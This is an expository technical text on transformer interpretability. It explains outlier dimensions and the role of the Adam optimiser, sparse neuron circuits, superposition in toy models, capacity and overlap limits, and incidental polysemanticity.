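Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any of the others. By the rotation argument, all the coordinates should behave alike. A feature with a random direction would contribute only about 1/√*d* of its size to any one of the *d* coordinates, so something must favour the coordinates themselves to produce such large values.

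Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outlier dimensions, which they defined as coordinates whose value ever went above 6 or below −6 on a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

They also wanted a measure without an arbitrary threshold, and chose kurtosis. For a list of numbers *x* with mean *μ*, it is

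kurtosis = mean of (*x* − *μ*)⁴ / (mean of (*x* − *μ*)²)²

Numbers from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme values make it much larger. For example, if 49 of 100 coordinates are 1, 49 are −1, one is 20 and one is −20, their kurtosis is about 40.

The test relies on the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction look like independent draws from a bell curve. If every feature has a random direction, an activation vector is a weighted sum of such draws, so its coordinates also follow a bell curve and should have a kurtosis of 3. A higher value means that some coordinates are special. A value of 3 doesn't prove that no coordinates are special, because features lined up with the coordinates could themselves have values that follow a bell curve.

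In the real model, kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, it dropped to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts.

They then considered which parts of the model could treat coordinates differently. One candidate was LayerNorm, a step that rescales the vector before each block reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own scale. Both operations have a different effect if the vector is rotated. They trained a model with a simpler version that skips the subtraction and uses one scale for all coordinates. This model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more extreme.

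Another possible cause, rounding error, appears not to explain why features align with coordinates. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping its largest features on their own coordinates. Rotating a trained model's weights should then harm its predictions, but the effect was tiny, smaller than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

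Finally, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the shared version, every block used the same rotation, so the blocks all worked in one set of coordinates and the stream in another. In the independent version, each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis of the vectors as the MLP layers receive them |
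|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

Both rotated models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need outlier dimensions to work well. In the shared version, the outliers followed the coordinates in which the blocks store their weights. In the independent version, where the blocks had no common coordinates, the outliers almost disappeared. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers produce the outliers jointly during training. They thought the optimiser was the most likely cause, but didn't claim to have proved it.

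### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Plain gradient descent, often called SGD, changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. If we rotate the weights, the gradient rotates with them, and so does the step. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for its gradient and *v* for the square of its gradient. It changes the weight by

−*η* × *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

where *η* is the learning rate and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. This gives weights with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get.

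Suppose the gradient for two weights stays at (3, 1). Adam divides it by √*v*, which is also (3, 1), so its step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45°, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1), but this is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Adam's direction therefore depends on the coordinates we choose, whereas SGD's step is proportional to (3, 1) in the original coordinates either way. This happens because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it doesn't give the same result as rotating it and then squaring.

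To test whether this causes the outliers, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 with different optimisers, including their own, OrthoAdam. It rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in those coordinates, and rotates the step back. They also replaced softmax, the function that sets how much attention each token receives, with a version whose weights can add up to less than the usual 1. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

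| Optimiser | Softmax | Scales in the normalisation step | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One for all coordinates | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (like Adam, but without *m*) | Modified | One for all coordinates | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | Modified | One for all coordinates | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | Modified | One for all coordinates | 33.4 | 3.2 |
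| OrthoAdam | Modified | One for all coordinates | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | One for all coordinates | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 26.7 | 380.9 |

The SGD runs support the case against Adam, but besides treating coordinates differently, SGD lacks Adam's separate step sizes, and Kaul and colleagues had to train the SGD models for eight times as long. OrthoAdam is a better test because it keeps separate step sizes but calculates them in different coordinates. With OrthoAdam, the outliers vanished and perplexity barely changed. The same happened in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, where OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis from 351.9 to 3.0, excluding the first token of each text.

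In the last two rows, restoring either ordinary softmax or a separate scale for each coordinate brought back very high kurtosis even with OrthoAdam, so Adam isn't the only possible cause. Softmax mainly affects the first token. In longer runs with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, average kurtosis was 446.4 for the first token and 20.2 for the rest. Elhage and colleagues' result with a single scale is also consistent with this, because their model was still trained with Adam, which can produce outliers.

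*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) provides further support. It tracks how kurtosis grows in a 130-million-parameter model trained on code. Raising Adam's *ε* slowed the growth. When *ε* is large compared with √*v*, Adam divides every gradient by almost the same number, so it behaves more like SGD. Lowering the learning rate also helped, as did switching to SOAP, an optimiser that rescales gradients in rotated coordinates.

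These experiments explain why some coordinates have unusually large values, but not what those coordinates represent. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates stood out whatever the text was, and they suspect these coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input. High kurtosis is therefore evidence that a basis is privileged, but not that human-readable features line up with it.

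Adam's dependence on coordinates also affects what a network learns, as Singh (2026) showed for attention in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. An attention head compares tokens using two weight matrices, the queries and the keys. Only their product affects the result, and rotating both matrices together leaves that product unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in a pair computed exactly the same function at the start, but one had rotated queries and keys. Both received the same data in the same order.

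With SGD, the two models stayed together except for rounding errors. With Adam, they separated at the first step, and their outputs then differed about 10,000 times more than those of a pair that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the models' query-key products had a relative difference of 56%. Adam kept the models together when it used one shared average of squared gradients for all the weights, so the separation must come from its usual separate averages for each weight. Ordinary Adam still commutes with reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs, much as a ReLU layer commutes with reordering and positive scaling.

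Another experiment by Singh shows why comparisons between Adam and SGD need care. The task was to recover a simple 40-by-40 matrix from incomplete measurements. Adam's error was 0.570, compared with 0.201 for the version with one shared average. A third version, which shared averages only within each row, restored the symmetry but kept different step sizes for different rows, and its error was 0.461. So only about 30% of Adam's disadvantage came from its dependence on coordinates, and the rest came from having unequal step sizes at all.

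Future language models may depend less on the coordinates in which developers store their weights. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales each gradient matrix as a whole, and Singh proved that it preserves the rotational symmetry of queries and keys. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, pretrained it with a version of Muon. But developers typically still use Adam for embeddings, which write directly to the residual stream, so outliers may persist in these models.

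### Circuits made of neurons

If activation functions tie features to neurons, explaining a model's behaviour should take fewer MLP neurons than residual stream coordinates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al.) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the activations inside each MLP layer with the layer's outputs.

The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". In some examples, another noun came between the subject and the verb. For each kind of unit, the researchers scored how much individual units contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, and took the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. They then replaced every other unit of that kind with its average activation. With a good circuit, the model keeps its preference when all the other units are replaced, and loses it when only the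 circuit's units are replaced.

Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs, even though each layer has 14,336 activations and only 4,096 outputs. The rotation argument explains why. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream, and unless that direction lies along a coordinate, it affects thousands of outputs, so it takes many output coordinates to capture what one neuron does. Adam may make some of those coordinates unusually large, but it evidently doesn't make them good units for describing this task.

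The researchers also compared neurons with the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many in interpretability had adopted because they believed neurons were too mixed to be useful. At first, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. The gap closed with a switch to RelP, a scoring method that replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when it traces effects backwards. About 200 neurons were then enough for an almost perfect circuit. Earlier comparisons had therefore underrated neurons, partly because they used MLP outputs and partly because their scores were noisier.

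The neurons in a circuit can also have recognisable roles. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a chat version of the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The scoring method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

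This is good evidence that individual neurons can affect a model's behaviour in ways a person can describe, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. The group for "say Austin" includes a neuron described as "words ending in 'un'", and the "Dallas" group includes one that responds mainly to Houston. Both descriptions came from an automatic system, and the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand. A neuron that helps with verb agreement may also do something unrelated on texts outside the task, and a circuit for one task would not reveal this.

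A small circuit also doesn't mean that a feature has its own neuron. Two hundred neurons are very few compared with the roughly 459,000 in the model's MLP layers, but the researchers say that comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The comparison with SAEs concerns how many units a circuit needs, not how clear each unit's meaning is. A neuron and an SAE latent can be equally useful in a circuit even if one responds to several unrelated things.

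## Superposition: storing more features than there are dimensions

Rotation can spread features over many neurons even when every feature could have its own perpendicular direction. A layer with more features to represent than dimensions must either drop some features or store them in superposition. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues take from Prieto and colleagues, overlapping directions count as superposition only if a decoder can recover the features' values. Whether a layer uses superposition therefore depends on which decoders are allowed and how much error is acceptable.

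### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list *x* of *m* feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a higher *S* means sparser features. An encoder squeezes the list into a hidden vector *h* with only *d* numbers, and a decoder tries to restore it:

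*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is *wᵢ*, the direction of feature *i*. To read that feature, the decoder takes the dot product of *h* with *wᵢ*, adds an offset *bᵢ* and applies the ReLU. Training chooses *W* and *b* to minimise the average of

*I₁*(*x₁* − *x′₁*)² + *I₂*(*x₂* − *x′₂*)² + … + *Iₘ*(*xₘ* − *x′ₘ*)²

where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*.

With 20 features of declining importance and five dimensions, a model without the ReLU always stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. The model with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but stored more than five when the features were sparser. The less important features overlapped first, forming pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

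### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand. Two independent features, *f₁* and *f₂*, are each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The layer has one neuron, and the features point in opposite directions, so *h* = *f₁* − *f₂*. The decoder estimates *f₁* as ReLU(*h*) and *f₂* as ReLU(−*h*).

| *f₁* | *f₂* | Probability | *h* | Decoded values | Squared error |
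|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | *p*² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are active, because they cancel, so the average total error is 2*p*². Storing *f₁* alone and always reading *f₂* as 0 has an average error of *p*, so sharing the neuron is better whenever *p* is below ½. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Guessing the dropped feature's average value instead of 0 would slightly reduce the error from dropping it, but sharing would still be better for any *p* below ⅓.

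A linear readout can't take advantage of this. The best linear estimate of *f₁* is *p* + *h*/2, which gives *p* + ½ instead of 1 when only *f₁* is active, and *p* − ½ instead of 0 when only *f₂* is. Linear estimates explain exactly half the variance of each feature (*R*² = ½), however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder's *R*² is 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), or 0.99 when *p* is 1%. A linear-regression probe would therefore make this layer look much less informative than it is. A linear classifier would do well because it applies a threshold, as the ReLU does.

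### Three features in a plane

Now put three features in two dimensions, with directions at 120° to each other:

*w₁* = (1, 0), *w₂* = (−½, √3/2), *w₃* = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these is −½. The decoder again reads each feature along its own direction and applies a ReLU.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Readings before the ReLU | Decoded values |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
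| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the decoder is exactly right, whatever the feature's strength. With two, it picks out the right features but halves their values. When all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so the hidden vector is the same as when none is active, and no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

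*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with values (⅓, 0, 0) has the same hidden vector as a salmon pink with values (1, ⅔, ⅔). If no colour can contain more than two of the three components, each vector corresponds to only one colour, but salmon and white, which contain all three, can no longer be represented.

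Both examples show why the ReLU version of the toy model uses superposition and the linear version doesn't. When features are sparse, most inputs that have any active features have just one. That feature produces negative readings for features whose directions point away from its own, and the ReLU turns these into zeros, so this overlap adds no error. A small negative offset *b* also removes small positive readings, though it shrinks the active feature's reading too. In the linear model, positive and negative overlap both add error, and storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss.

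### Which features share a dimension

A feature in the toy model can get its own dimension, share one, or be dropped. The two-feature example shows how sparsity and importance determine the outcome. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, the average losses are:

- *I* × *p* for dropping the second feature
- *p* for dropping the first
- (1 + *I*) × *p*² for sharing

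If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, sharing the dimension gives the lowest loss when *I* is between 1/9 and 9. Dropping the second feature is best when *I* is below 1/9, and giving it the dimension to itself is best when *I* is above 9. If each feature is active on only 1% of inputs, the range widens to between 1/99 and 99.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found the same three outcomes with sharp boundaries between them. They saw a similarly abrupt change with five features in two dimensions. When the features were equally important and each was active on 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushed the other directions away from its own. Making it much rarer instead caused the pentagon to collapse suddenly into two pairs of opposite directions,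 and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

Correlation matters because the errors come from features that are active together. Suppose the two features in the one-neuron example are active at the same time with probability *q*, which need not equal *p*². The error from sharing is then 2*q*, so sharing is better than dropping a feature if the second feature is active less than half the time when the first is active. "Is in French" and "is in German" could share a dimension with almost no error even if both were common, because few texts are in both languages. If two features always occurred together, storing them in opposite directions would be the worst choice, but storing them in the same direction would preserve both perfectly.

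Shi and colleagues report that Prieto and colleagues found that correlated features in trained toy models can help reconstruct each other, and that their directions form clusters and rings. Some overlap therefore does more than save space. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls overlap incidental when it comes from packing unrelated features together, and structural when it reflects a real relationship, such as the order of the days of the week. A tool that separates every overlapping feature would lose the structural overlap.

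### Capacity, or fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature has. The capacity of feature *i* is

*Cᵢ* = (*wᵢ*·*wᵢ*)² / [(*wᵢ*·*w₁*)² + (*wᵢ*·*w₂*)² + … + (*wᵢ*·*wₘ*)²]

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and falls as overlaps grow. For example, each of the three directions at 120° has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. A dropped feature has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all the features add up to at most *d*, the number of dimensions.

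| Arrangement | Features | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to all others | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | ½ | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | ⅔ | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | ⅖ | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | ¾ | 3 |

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the same quantity "dimensionality". In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered around these fractions because the features had split into small groups, each with one of these shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular shapes were partly specific to their model. Ivanov and colleagues have since proved that when the features in this model use up all the available capacity, they must divide into mutually perpendicular groups, with directions spread evenly within each group. This explains much of the regularity, but only in the toy model. In a related model with a different activation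 function, Scherlis and colleagues found that the features formed one large, less regular group.

They also derived a general rule for distributing capacity. At the optimum, slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets its own dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when the feature already has nearly a full dimension, and it is dropped if even its first small amount of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

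In their model, the task is to add up the squares of the features, each weighted by its importance *v*, and the optimal capacity has an exact formula. It depends on the kurtosis, *k*, of a feature's values across inputs, which tends to be high for sparse features. If *k* is 3 or less, no features share dimensions, and the most important ones each get a whole dimension. If *k* is above 3, the capacity is

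*C* = [(*k* − 1)(*v*/*λ*) − 2] / (*k* − 3)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The constant *λ* is set so that the capacities add up to *d*. For a feature that is zero except on one input in 11, where it is equally likely to be a fixed positive number or its negative, *k* is 11. Such features are dropped if their importance is below 0.2*λ*, have half a dimension at 0.6*λ*, and have a full dimension from *λ* upwards. The threshold of 3 applies only to this model and its squared-error loss, so we can't use it to predict which features a language model will store in superposition.

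### A lower limit on overlap

However cleverly a network arranges *m* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable when *m* is greater than *d*. If we square the dot product of each direction with every other direction and add up the results, the total is at least

*m*(*m* − *d*)/*d*

The two-feature example has a total of 2, the triangle 1.5 and the pentagon 7.5, all at this limit. The limit can be derived by putting all the dot products in an *m*-by-*m* table, including each direction with itself. The table has at most *d* nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to *m*. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and this sum is smallest, at *m*²/*d*, when *d* eigenvalues all equal *m*/*d*. Subtracting *m* for the ones on the diagonal leaves the formula.

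When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap between two directions is at least about 1/*d*. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, this minimum corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.01, however many features there are. One such overlap is harmless, but interference from many active features can add up.

Shi and colleagues also give the minimum error for linear readouts of uncorrelated features with equal variance. If the decoder reads each feature along the direction that stores it, the total squared error is at least *m*(*m* − *d*)/*d* times the variance of one feature. Choosing the best reading directions lowers this minimum to (*m* − *d*) times the variance. With two features in one dimension, this is half the variance per feature, which is why the linear readout could not exceed *R*² = ½. Sparsity doesn't reduce this minimum relative to the features' variance.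 It helps only if the decoder is nonlinear, or if we care about error on sparse inputs rather than the average share of variance explained.

### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues use a standard result about random directions to show how many features can have small overlaps. If each coordinate of each direction in *d* dimensions is randomly +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, about e^(*dμ*²/4) directions can have pairwise overlaps smaller than *μ*. With *μ* = 0.1, a layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for about 28,000 directions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this count, to about 780 million.

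A network with 780 million features is only guaranteed to read them correctly when few are active at once. If five are active at strength 1, their combined interference on an inactive feature is below 0.5 and each active feature reads above 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies all five correctly. This guarantee fails with many more active features. Doubling the number of active features without increasing the error requires halving the overlaps, which takes a layer four times as wide. So for *k* active features, this method needs a width proportional to *k*² log *m*.

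A more powerful decoder needs much less width. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a width of order

*k* log(*m*/*k*)

is enough to recover every combination of up to *k* active features exactly. The decoder considers every list of feature values that could have produced the hidden vector and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, whereas the next layer of a network has only weighted sums and an activation function. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore treats the limits from compressed sensing as upper limits on superposition in its own model, which has a weaker decoder.

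Garg and colleagues proved that a linear decoder can't come close to the compressed-sensing width. If one fixed direction has to read each feature, the layer's width must be at least of order

(*k*² / log *k*) × log(*m*/*k*)

The proof is based on how strongly each feature's reading direction responds to every other feature. In a narrow layer, any large enough set of features must include two that interfere substantially, so some feature has at least 2*k* others that each disturb its reading by more than *ε*/*k*, where *ε* is the allowed error. At least *k* of these disturbances have the same sign, so an input that activates those *k* features shifts the reading by more than *ε*.

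The theorem assumes that the layer stores features linearly, that their values lie between −1 and 1, and that *m* is large compared with *k*. Every reading must be within *ε* of the true value for every combination of up to *k* active features. Garg and colleagues proved the same limit for yes-or-no features that a linear classifier only has to detect. The limit also holds if an offset and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, are added to each reading.

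The decoder can handle far more active features if it only has to work for most combinations of them, rather than every combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the toy model's decoder with yes-or-no features, requiring only that it identify which ones are active. It works for the worst combinations with up to about √*d* active features, consistent with the quadratic requirement, and almost always works for random combinations with up to about *d*/log *m*. Real features are neither random nor chosen to make decoding fail, so the true limit for a language model could be anywhere between these two. Neither theorem gives the number of features a model actually stores.

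### Computing with shared neurons

So far the layer has only had to preserve existing values. Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, and doing this with overlapping features is harder.

Hänni and colleagues also designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of yes-or-no features. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1), but covering every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons. In their layer, each neuron instead adds a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it activates when at least two of those features are active. To read *A* AND *B*, a linear readout averages the neurons connected to both features.

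For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each has a 10% chance of being connected to any feature. About 100 neurons are connected to features *A* and *B*. About ten of those are also connected to a third feature, *C*, and about one of those ten is also connected to a fourth, *D*.

| Active features | Average of the neurons for *A* AND *B* | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0 | 0 |
| *A* and *C* | 0.1 | 0 |
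| *C* and *D* | 0.01 | 0 |
| *A* and *B* | 1 | 1 |
| *A*, *B* and *C* | 1.1 | 1 |

When few features are active, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer for a typical pair. The same neurons compute the AND for all 499,500 pairs, so each neuron contributes to about 5,000 ANDs and is extremely polysemantic. Each AND is also spread over about 100 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active features, the width this method needs grows more slowly than any power of the total number of features. But the proof concerns very large numbers of features. Its width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, and Shi and colleagues point out that this power is about 25 billion for a million features. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the required width grows roughly with the square root of their number.

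Errors can also build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. On nearly all sparse inputs, a network with these added layers can imitate a deep logical circuit that is wider than the network itself.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on this kind of computation by counting. Suppose a network must be able to output any chosen list of 1,000 ANDs in any order, with only its weights changing from one task to another. The orderings alone number 1,000 factorial, and it takes about 8,500 bits to specify one of them. The weights must contain at least that many bits. In general, computing *M* features requires on the order of *M* log *M* bits. If a network has *n* neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, it has on the order of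 *n*² bits, so it can compute at most about

*n*² / log *n*

features. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit and make no errors when at most two input features are active. By contrast, a layer can store a number of features that grows exponentially with its width. They conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network can compute.

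This limit is compatible with the construction by Hänni and colleagues, even though their construction computes more ANDs with fewer neurons. The limit applies to a network design that must be able to perform every task in a large family. Computing all the pairwise ANDs is a single fixed task, so the network's weights don't need to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. Training a language model could in principle produce very many different functions, so the limit is probably relevant to language models, but nobody has shown that its assumptions hold for them.

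### Does training find such solutions?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have found a case where it does. They trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, a task they called compressed computation. A network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.0833 per active feature. Their network had a lower loss, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 ReLUs.

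Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found another explanation, which they set out in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The original network first stored its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions were nearly but not exactly perpendicular, so small amounts of each input leaked into the others. A residual connection carried the leakage to the output, where the neurons could lower the loss by correcting it. In effect, the neurons were learning

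ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the matrix *M* describes the leakage. When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution. A network trained with leakage also lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it. Increasing the leakage improved the loss up to a point, as we would expect if the advantage came from correcting leakage. They couldn't fully explain how the trained network worked, but these tests are strong evidence against the original interpretation.

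In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. The network still computed half of the 100 features and ignored the rest when trained with the usual squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

The exponent can change whether sharing gives a lower loss than ignoring a feature. Suppose a network can either ignore one of two features, with errors of 0 and 1, or let them share, with an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 for ignoring and 1.28 for sharing, so ignoring one feature gives the lower loss. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so sharing does. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

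In the trained network, each feature activates a particular set of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The decoder identifies a feature by its set. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to another feature's neurons. For every pair they tested, including all pairs with sets of equal size, the network's strongest output was then the second feature.

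They also rebuilt the network from these sets and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the decoder. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas ignoring half the features gave a loss 28 times as high. New sets of five neurons, designed to overlap as little as possible, worked equally well. The general pattern therefore matters much more than which neurons belong to which feature.

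This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce computation in superposition, and the pattern resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. But the network has only one hidden layer, and its outputs are systematically too small, which limits interference. Its solution also depends on an unusual loss. Language models are trained with cross-entropy rather than squared or fourth-power error, so we can't infer from this experiment how much of their computation is in superposition.

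### Evidence from real networks

Superposition in language models is clearest in how they represent tokens. As Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a model may have more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions. If every token has its own vector, many vectors must overlap.

Liu and colleagues asked whether this overlap could explain why wider models have lower loss. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features were more common than others. To vary the amount of superposition, they changed a term in the training rule that shrinks or enlarges the weights. With little superposition, the model stored only the most common features, and its loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. With strong superposition, it stored all of them, and the loss came from overlap. Squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/*d*,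 so doubling the width halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Shi and colleagues then compared this prediction with four families of open language models. They reported that loss scaled as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. Token frequencies fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank, and for such frequencies the toy model with little superposition predicts that loss would fall much more slowly as width increases.

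The measurements of overlap come from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns a hidden vector into a score for every possible next token. Each token counts as a feature here, so the measurements show that the head stores tokens in superposition, but not that the MLP neurons in earlier layers do the same for features such as "is in French". The matching exponents are only indirect evidence that overlap causes the improvement, because other theories of scaling also predict power laws. A stronger test would be to change the overlap in a language model and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

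Evidence about the earlier layers is weaker. If networks compute in superposition, they should be able to correct small errors in their activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small barely affected its output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction, and a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites later work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that found signs of error correction for specific features in large language models, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

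Among MLP neurons, the most direct evidence is still the set of neurons that jointly detect "social security" and each respond to unrelated phrases. Researchers can't easily get from such cases to a general estimate because they have no complete list of a model's features to compare with its number of dimensions. The theory also assumes that features are sparse, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction are. A feature active on most inputs would interfere with others much more often, so it would be poorly suited to sharing a dimension.

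## Why features spread even when there is room

Features must overlap when a layer has fewer dimensions than features. But even in a layer with enough neurons for every feature, a neuron can respond to several features, and a feature can spread over several neurons.

### Features that start on the same neuron

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues trained small autoencoders with *n* features and *m* neurons, where *m* was at least as large as *n*, so no feature had to share a neuron. As in the toy model of superposition, the decoder read each feature along the direction that stored it and applied a ReLU. Each training input activated exactly one feature. The loss included an L1 penalty, a constant *λ* times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

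Giving every feature its own neuron solves this task. Two features can also share a neuron, with weights of +1 and −1, like the opposite pairs in superposition. They don't cancel because they are never active together.

At the start of training, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. If we ignore interference between features, the size of each weight *w* then changes at a rate proportional to

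(1 − *L*²) × |*w*| − *λ*

where *L* is the length of the feature's whole list of weights. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 on three neurons and *λ* is 0.11. Then *L*² is 0.56, and the three rates are 0.154, 0.066 and −0.022. The largest weight grows fastest and the smallest shrinks. As *L* approaches 1, the growth term weakens but the penalty doesn't, so the middle weight eventually shrinks too. The feature ends up on the neuron where it happened to start with the largest weight.

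Two features can have their largest starting weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU blocks the interference and the neuron continues to represent both.

With four features and six neurons, there are six pairs of features, and each pair has a one-in-six chance of starting on the same neuron. We should therefore expect one collision on average. Half of all collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is 0.5. In general, it is about

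*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/*m* × 1/2 ≈ *n*²/(4*m*)

Lecomte and colleagues tested this formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/*m*, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. The formula gives these values:

| Neurons | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
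| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

The network would need about 16,000 neurons for its 256 features to bring the expected number of collisions down to one. Adding neurons is therefore a very inefficient way to prevent these collisions, because the number needed grows with the square of the number of features.

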